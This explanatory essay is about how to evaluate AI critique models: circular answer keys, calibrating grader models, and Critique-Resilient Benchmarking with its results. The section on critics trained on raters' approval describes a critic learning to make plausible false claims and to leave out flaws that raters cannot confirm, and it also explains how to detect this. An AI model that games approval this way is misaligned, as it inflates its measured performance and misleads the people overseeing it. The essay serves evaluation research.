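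The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies not to use results revised in this way. To get unbiased estimates, it wants them to use a proper reference standard to recheck at least some of the cases where the tests agree. It also warns that a comparison standard that includes the new test's own results will probably favor that test. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* offers a simple model for benchmarks, because its researchers investigated the disagreements and published the findings without using them to recalculate the test's performance.

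The third test can also share the new test's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* examined studies of a new test based on PCR, a method of copying DNA. The researchers in those studies had used other PCR tests to settle disagreements between the new test and the standard methods. These generally confirmed the new test's result when only the new test was positive, but more often confirmed the standard methods' result when only the standard methods were positive. A developer takes a similar risk by settling disputes about a critic with a model from the critic's own family.

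Ebadian and colleagues did recheck cases of agreement. They reviewed 41 pairs that all three leading models had solved and found that three were invalid. After weighting the results to match the whole benchmark, they estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. The estimate would have been about 90% if they had reviewed only the pairs that at least one of these models got wrong and assumed that the rest were valid.

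### Graders calibrated on confirmed flaws

People can't check every critique, so developers often use a model that imitates human verdicts as the grader. This adds a step to the circle, because the grader learns from flaws that critics revealed and then scores critics. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its data. People scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on human scores labeled the other 39, so most of the apparent agreement with ground truth is agreement with that model.

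A small sample of trusted verdicts can correct a biased grader. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a critic's 10,000 claims. Experts then use all the evidence to check a random 200 of the 10,000 and accept 60%, while the grader accepts 72% of the same 200. The grader's acceptance rate is about 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the critic's precision is 58%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much expert work this can save. If a grader is right no more often than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at best double the value of the expert sample, however many of them there are. The 200 expert verdicts could be worth up to 400, but never 4,000. With ρ as the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, the sample's value grows by a factor of at most

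1 / (1 − ρ²)

and ρ² cannot exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model.

A grader that agrees closely with experts can still rank critics in the wrong order. If it gives the right verdict 90% of the time, it may overstate one critic's precision by ten points and understate another's by ten, so it can reverse the order of two critics that are almost 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues also describe an extreme case with yes-or-no questions. If several models are right wherever the grader is right, and also on some questions where it is wrong, the grader ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, because a model loses a point each time it avoids one of the grader's mistakes.

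The factor-of-two limit doesn't necessarily apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it is for a rater or grader with a complete witness. The limit therefore matters most for critiques that come without one. Dorner and colleagues add that it also applies to crowdworkers if they are less accurate than the model they are judging.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate. But statistical corrections can only bring a grader closer to whatever standard the developer trusts. If the experts in the example accepted some claims because the critic argued them well, the corrected 58% includes their errors.

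### Critics trained on raters' approval

Grading a fixed critic doesn't change the kinds of mistakes it makes. But if developers train a critic on raters' approval, it can learn which mistakes raters miss.

Suppose a critic makes 100 claims, of which 60 are real flaws, 20 are clumsy false claims and 20 are plausible false claims. Raters accept 90% of the real flaws, 5% of the clumsy claims and 50% of the plausible ones. They accept 65 claims in total, and 83% of those are real flaws. Now suppose training teaches the critic to replace its clumsy false claims with plausible ones. Raters then accept 74 claims, nine more than before, but the critic still identifies only 60 real flaws, and the share of accepted claims that are real flaws falls to 73%.

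A developer who measures progress with the same raters would see only the improvement. Training can also teach a critic to omit real flaws that raters can't confirm. Those flaws were never in the answer key, so omitting them doesn't lower the critic's measured recall.

To detect either change, the developer has to hold out a test from training, such as new planted flaws with written descriptions, or programs with hidden tests. If approval rises but the score on that test doesn't, the critic has probably become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

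### Which link does each remedy cut?

In blind rediscovery, another person reviews the answer without seeing the critique. If they report the same flaw, the critic can't have persuaded them. But a failure to rediscover a flaw proves little. If three readers worked independently and each had a 27% chance of finding a given flaw, the rate for unaided raters in the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, at least one of them would find it only about 61% of the time. Counting only rediscovered flaws would therefore discard many of the real flaws that people can recognize but not find.

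A less demanding version tells the second reader where to look but withholds the critic's argument. The reader might see the phrase "judges and ministry staff" and the relevant source passage, and then have to say what, if anything, is wrong. Knowing the location still gives the reader a hint. Hiding only the critic's name helps much less, because it prevents favoritism towards a particular model but doesn't make a bad argument less convincing.

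A failing test or a machine-checked proof also lets people confirm a flaw without relying on the critic's argument, and it works for flaws that nobody would rediscover. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, downgrades any finding to a note if no test demonstrates it. The test must still match what the task requires. Dong reexamined 20 objections to programs that had passed their hidden tests, and ran each program and a reference solution on the inputs that the critic had named. Two programs gave different results from the reference, nine gave the same results, and nine objections yielded no usable input. Dong did not call any of the objections true or false on this basis. The reference might do something that the task doesn't require, and a program that handles one input correctly might still have the flaw.

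Checking flaws by execution doesn't solve the problem of coverage and may make it worse. Paina and colleagues found that 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 4.7% of the agents' findings. Another 3.8% of the fixed bugs needed someone to look at the output, compared with 0.7% of the agents' findings. An answer key limited to flaws that a simple automated test can confirm would probably favor critics that specialize in such flaws.

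Grading critics by later outcomes can remove both links, provided that the critique didn't cause those outcomes. The maintainers in *PROBE* never saw the reports under test, so those reports could not have influenced what they fixed. But similar AI tools may have influenced the maintainers during those 18 months, which would make the grading partly circular again.

Outcomes are also slow and incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years. So although a later fix can support a critic's claim, the lack of one does not refute it.

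**Rechecking a random sample of unflagged cases** keeps the key from being limited to what critics report. Suppose critics have found confirmed flaws in 50 of a program's 1,000 functions. Experts thoroughly examine a random 100 of the other 950 and find flaws in four. That suggests the critics missed about 38 flawed functions and found about 57% of the total. Unlike capture–recapture, this method does not need critics with independent blind spots. But a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The critics could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 10 to 90 flawed functions, which would put their recall between 36% and 83%.

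The estimate also depends on how well the experts search. If they find only half of the flaws in the functions they examine, the true number is probably nearer 76 than 38. If they use one of the critics to help them search, that critic's blind spots will skew the estimate again. The experts need a slower and more thorough method than the critics use, such as exhaustive testing or several separate reviews of each function. A developer who can't do that for the whole program may be able to do it for 100 functions.

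## Can an answer count as correct because no criticism of it was upheld?

Hidden tests, expert searches and machine-checked proofs all need some way to establish what is right. Where none exists, a developer could treat an answer as correct until a critic shows otherwise. Marro and colleagues based Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, presented at ICML 2026, on this rule. They intend it for a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write questions hard enough for the best models, supply trusted answers or check a whole solution. People may still be able to recognize a specific error once a critic has pointed it out, so that is their only task in the benchmark.

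### Correctness without an answer key

An answer to a question is critique-resilient if a verifier, who rules on critiques from a given set of critics, upholds none claiming that the answer is incorrect or obscure. Whether an answer qualifies depends on the critics and on the verifier's budget, which limits the effort spent on each critique. A flawed proof may therefore be critique-resilient against weak critics but not strong ones, or when the verifier has ten minutes per critique but not an hour.

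A critic who claims that an answer is incorrect has to identify an error, for example with a counterexample. A critic who claims that it is obscure has to identify a gap, such as an unjustified key step, that stops the verifier from checking the answer within the budget. The answer fails if the verifier upholds either claim. The critic can also claim that the question is ill-posed, for instance because it has two incompatible readings. If the verifier agrees, the benchmark drops the question.

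Under the obscurity rule, an answer can fail without being wrong. The rule stops models from winning by leaving out the hard steps. It might also reject the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe, because those arguments take too long to check, but it would reject a sound argument of the same length too.

### One question from start to finish

One question is about a compact self-adjoint operator, roughly an infinite matrix, and its eigenvalues, a list of characteristic numbers λ₁, λ₂, …. The task is to prove that the eigenvalues approach zero, state when the sum of |λₙ|² is finite, and explain why this matters.

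The model that writes a question must first answer it. Every other model then looks for faults in the question and in that answer, and a single upheld critique disqualifies the question. This check should keep out questions that nobody can answer.

If the question passes, each of the other models answers it. If the question's author accepts an answer, it immediately counts as correct. If the author criticizes it, the author and the answering model can debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and the six remaining models then vote. A unanimous vote settles the dispute. Otherwise, a person reads the claim, the evidence and the debate, and rules on that claim alone.

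In a dispute that Marro and colleagues reproduce, an answer to the question about eigenvalues called the square root of the sum of |λₙ|² the "trace norm". A critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the |λₙ|. A rater can confirm that the two differ by trying the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose squares add up to about 1.64 but whose own sum is infinite. The critic also objected to a claim about writing such operators as integrals, and the answering model conceded both points. Five of the six model judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted against it, although it wrote that the critique was valid, so the dispute went to a person.

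The verdict on the norm is easy to trust, but the benchmark treats it as a verdict on the whole answer. The critic had called the first two parts essentially correct, yet one substantive error in the third part makes the answer fail. The rules can also lead to the opposite error. If adjudicators see that an answer is wrong, but not for the reason the critic gave, they must reject the critique, and the wrong answer counts as correct.

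### What happened to the answers

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with another model's answer. Even with up to five attempts per area, GPT-3.5 produced a question that passed the feasibility check in only 8 areas, while the four strongest models managed it in all 44. That left 271 questions and 1,897 pairings. The published totals imply these outcomes:

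| What happened | Pairings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author accepted the answer | 1,201 | Counts as correct |
| The author objected, and adjudicators rejected the objection | 25 | Counts as correct |
| The author objected, and adjudicators upheld the objection | 593 | Fails |
| The model gave no answer | 78 | Fails |

People ruled on only 44 of the disputes. The model judges were unanimous on the rest, and no person checked those verdicts, even though different models often make the same mistakes. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, so even their verdicts may have depended partly on AI. They also ruled on 142 other claims, mostly from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts to write valid questions. Ruling on all 186 claims took about 90 hours, or roughly half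 an hour per claim.

To rank the models, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings:

P(the answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. If β exceeds α + δ by 2, the answer has an 88% chance of surviving. When the researchers fitted the formula to some of the questions, it predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for a baseline that used only the overall survival rate. The ranking of answering models also correlated with scores on three established contests, AIME (0.85), BRUMO (0.83) and HMMT (0.82).

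Those correlations come from only eight models, four that scored between 82% and 98% on the contests and four that scored between 1% and 28%. A ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. So the benchmark clearly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but the correlations are limited evidence that it can rank the models within each group.

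Even a perfect ranking would not prove that individual verdicts are right. Suppose critics miss 30% of every model's wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time would then pass 93% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time would pass 72%. The ranking would be correct, but one in six of the weaker model's passing answers would be wrong.

### Can weak adjudicators replace people?

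People may one day have to judge critiques of work far beyond their own ability. Marro and colleagues simulated this by replacing the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The resulting rankings of answering models correlated with the original ranking at between 0.98 and 1. On their website, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

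The test was too easy to support that conclusion. If the models replaced people only as final adjudicators, they could change at most 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, about 2%. Even if they had ruled on every dispute, they could have matched the benchmark's verdict in 593 of 618 cases, or 96%, by upholding every objection without reading it. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original ranking exactly, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro swapped two neighboring models, which suggests that the rankings are a poor measure of adjudication skill.

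Marro and colleagues also report that individual verdicts by all eight models, including the weak ones, consistently agreed with those of people. This is more direct evidence, but a model can agree without checking the mathematics. Model judges were told that a concession by the answering model confirms the critique, so in the dispute about the norm, a judge could have reached the right verdict by reading the concession. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that one judge model did its own checking when it had no agreement between the debaters to rely on, but took shortcuts when it saw opening arguments from both sides, even in cases where its verdict was right.

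A better test would give weak adjudicators equal numbers of true and false critiques, without showing them any concessions, and compare their verdicts with answers established in some other way.

### Wrong answers that passed

Of the 1,226 answers that counted as correct, 98% passed because the question's author accepted them. The definition allows for a set of critics, but at this stage each answer had only one. For questions written by GPT-3.5, that critic was GPT-3.5. Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately but decided against it, because the outcomes alone can't show whether an answer was accepted because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

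Marro and colleagues measured the critics' reliability against the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, GPT-5.4 judged 16% to 99% of answers correct but agreed with 88% to 96% of critiques. GPT-3.5 had the lowest share of correct answers but one of the highest agreement rates, 95%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

The published figures suggest, however, that this comparison left out the answers critics had accepted. Beside each agreement rate *A* is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the data contain no cases where the critic and GPT-5.4 both find an answer sound, then:

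F1 = 2*A* / (1 + *A*)

For GPT-3.5 this gives 2 × 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976, the published score, and the other seven models match to within about 0.001. Critics accepted 1,201 answers, so if the comparison had included accepted answers, it should have contained many cases of shared approval. The agreement rates therefore probably measure how often the reported flaws were real. They are not evidence that critics rarely missed flaws, which is what matters for an answer that passed.

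Marro and colleagues also looked for missed errors by having GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. It judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible. Where that judgement is right, at least one of the two surviving answers is wrong. The count may also be too low, since compatible answers can share a mistake.

Most of the conflicts involved weak models. GPT-3.5's surviving answers conflicted with those of each of five other models, including GPT-5.2, on 9 of 62 questions. If the other models were right, about 15% of these GPT-3.5 answers were wrong. Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs conflicted. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as critics improve. But the comparison groups the pairs by which models answered, not by which models criticized. Strong models may have made fewer mistakes for critics to miss,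 or made the same mistakes as each other.

### The case for a relative standard

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism is weaker than being correct. If no valid witness appears, we know only that the answer survived scrutiny. They note that ordinary benchmarks also rely on imperfect proxies, and they consider the relative standard an advantage because researchers can later run stronger critics on the same questions. The researchers' newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes the results with similar caution, as initial evidence that the method can produce usable rankings.

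Rerunning critics can expose wrong answers that passed earlier, which is an advantage over a fixed answer key that nobody revisits, though it doesn't prove the remaining answers correct. Stronger critics may also write more convincing false critiques, so the adjudicators would need retesting. A model's old score is comparable with a new one only if the same critics have checked both sets of answers.

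Developers have applied the same idea to training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model check each proof several times, then ran further checks on whether the reported problems were real. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received the top label. This procedure completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

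Their final system also kept revising proofs until one passed 64 checks. Experts graded its best proofs for 24 contest problems and judged 20 fully correct. All 20 had passed every check. This is encouraging, but 64 checks by one model are not independent. If each check has a 5% chance of catching an error, 64 independent checks will catch it about 96% of the time, but more checks won't help if the model can't recognize the error at all.

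### Other ways to settle whether an answer is right

Similar contests use different standards of correctness. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote problems for one another. A verifier model examined a problem only if at least one solver disagreed with the author's answer. On about 39% of the problems, every solver agreed with the author, and the benchmark accepted the answer unchecked. When a second model rechecked 414 problems, the two verifiers chose different answers on two of them, and each was wrong once. Agreement among solvers is better evidence than one critic's acceptance, but the solvers can all make the same mistake.

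In contrast, *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses no critics. Models set puzzles as short programs, and a solution is any input that makes the program return "true", so running the program shows whether an answer is correct. The model that sets a puzzle must also solve it, or it loses the round.

This works only if the answer is an object that a program can test. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved mathematical conjectures, points out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. The benchmark therefore requires formal proofs. Marro and colleagues correctly object that many tasks are hard to formalize and that the formal statement may not match the intended question. If an AI writes a formal proof too long to read, people can rely on the proof checker and read only the statement and its definitions. Marro and colleagues are therefore wrong that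 people would have to trust the AI.

Experts can referee proofs that nobody has formalized. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark for which thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Referees judge the whole proof instead of waiting for a critic to object. But their verdicts are partly subjective, and they must repeat the work for every new system.

### How much survival says about one answer

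If no criticism of an answer is upheld, how strongly that suggests the answer is correct depends on how often critics expose wrong answers. Researchers can't get that rate from the record of upheld critiques. They would have to estimate it from answers they already know to be wrong, ideally ones that resemble the mistakes models make on the benchmark.

Without that estimate, a developer can use survival to rank models or to choose which answers to examine next, but should not mark a surviving answer as correct in an answer key. The key should instead record "no upheld critique", along with the critics, the adjudicators and the budget.
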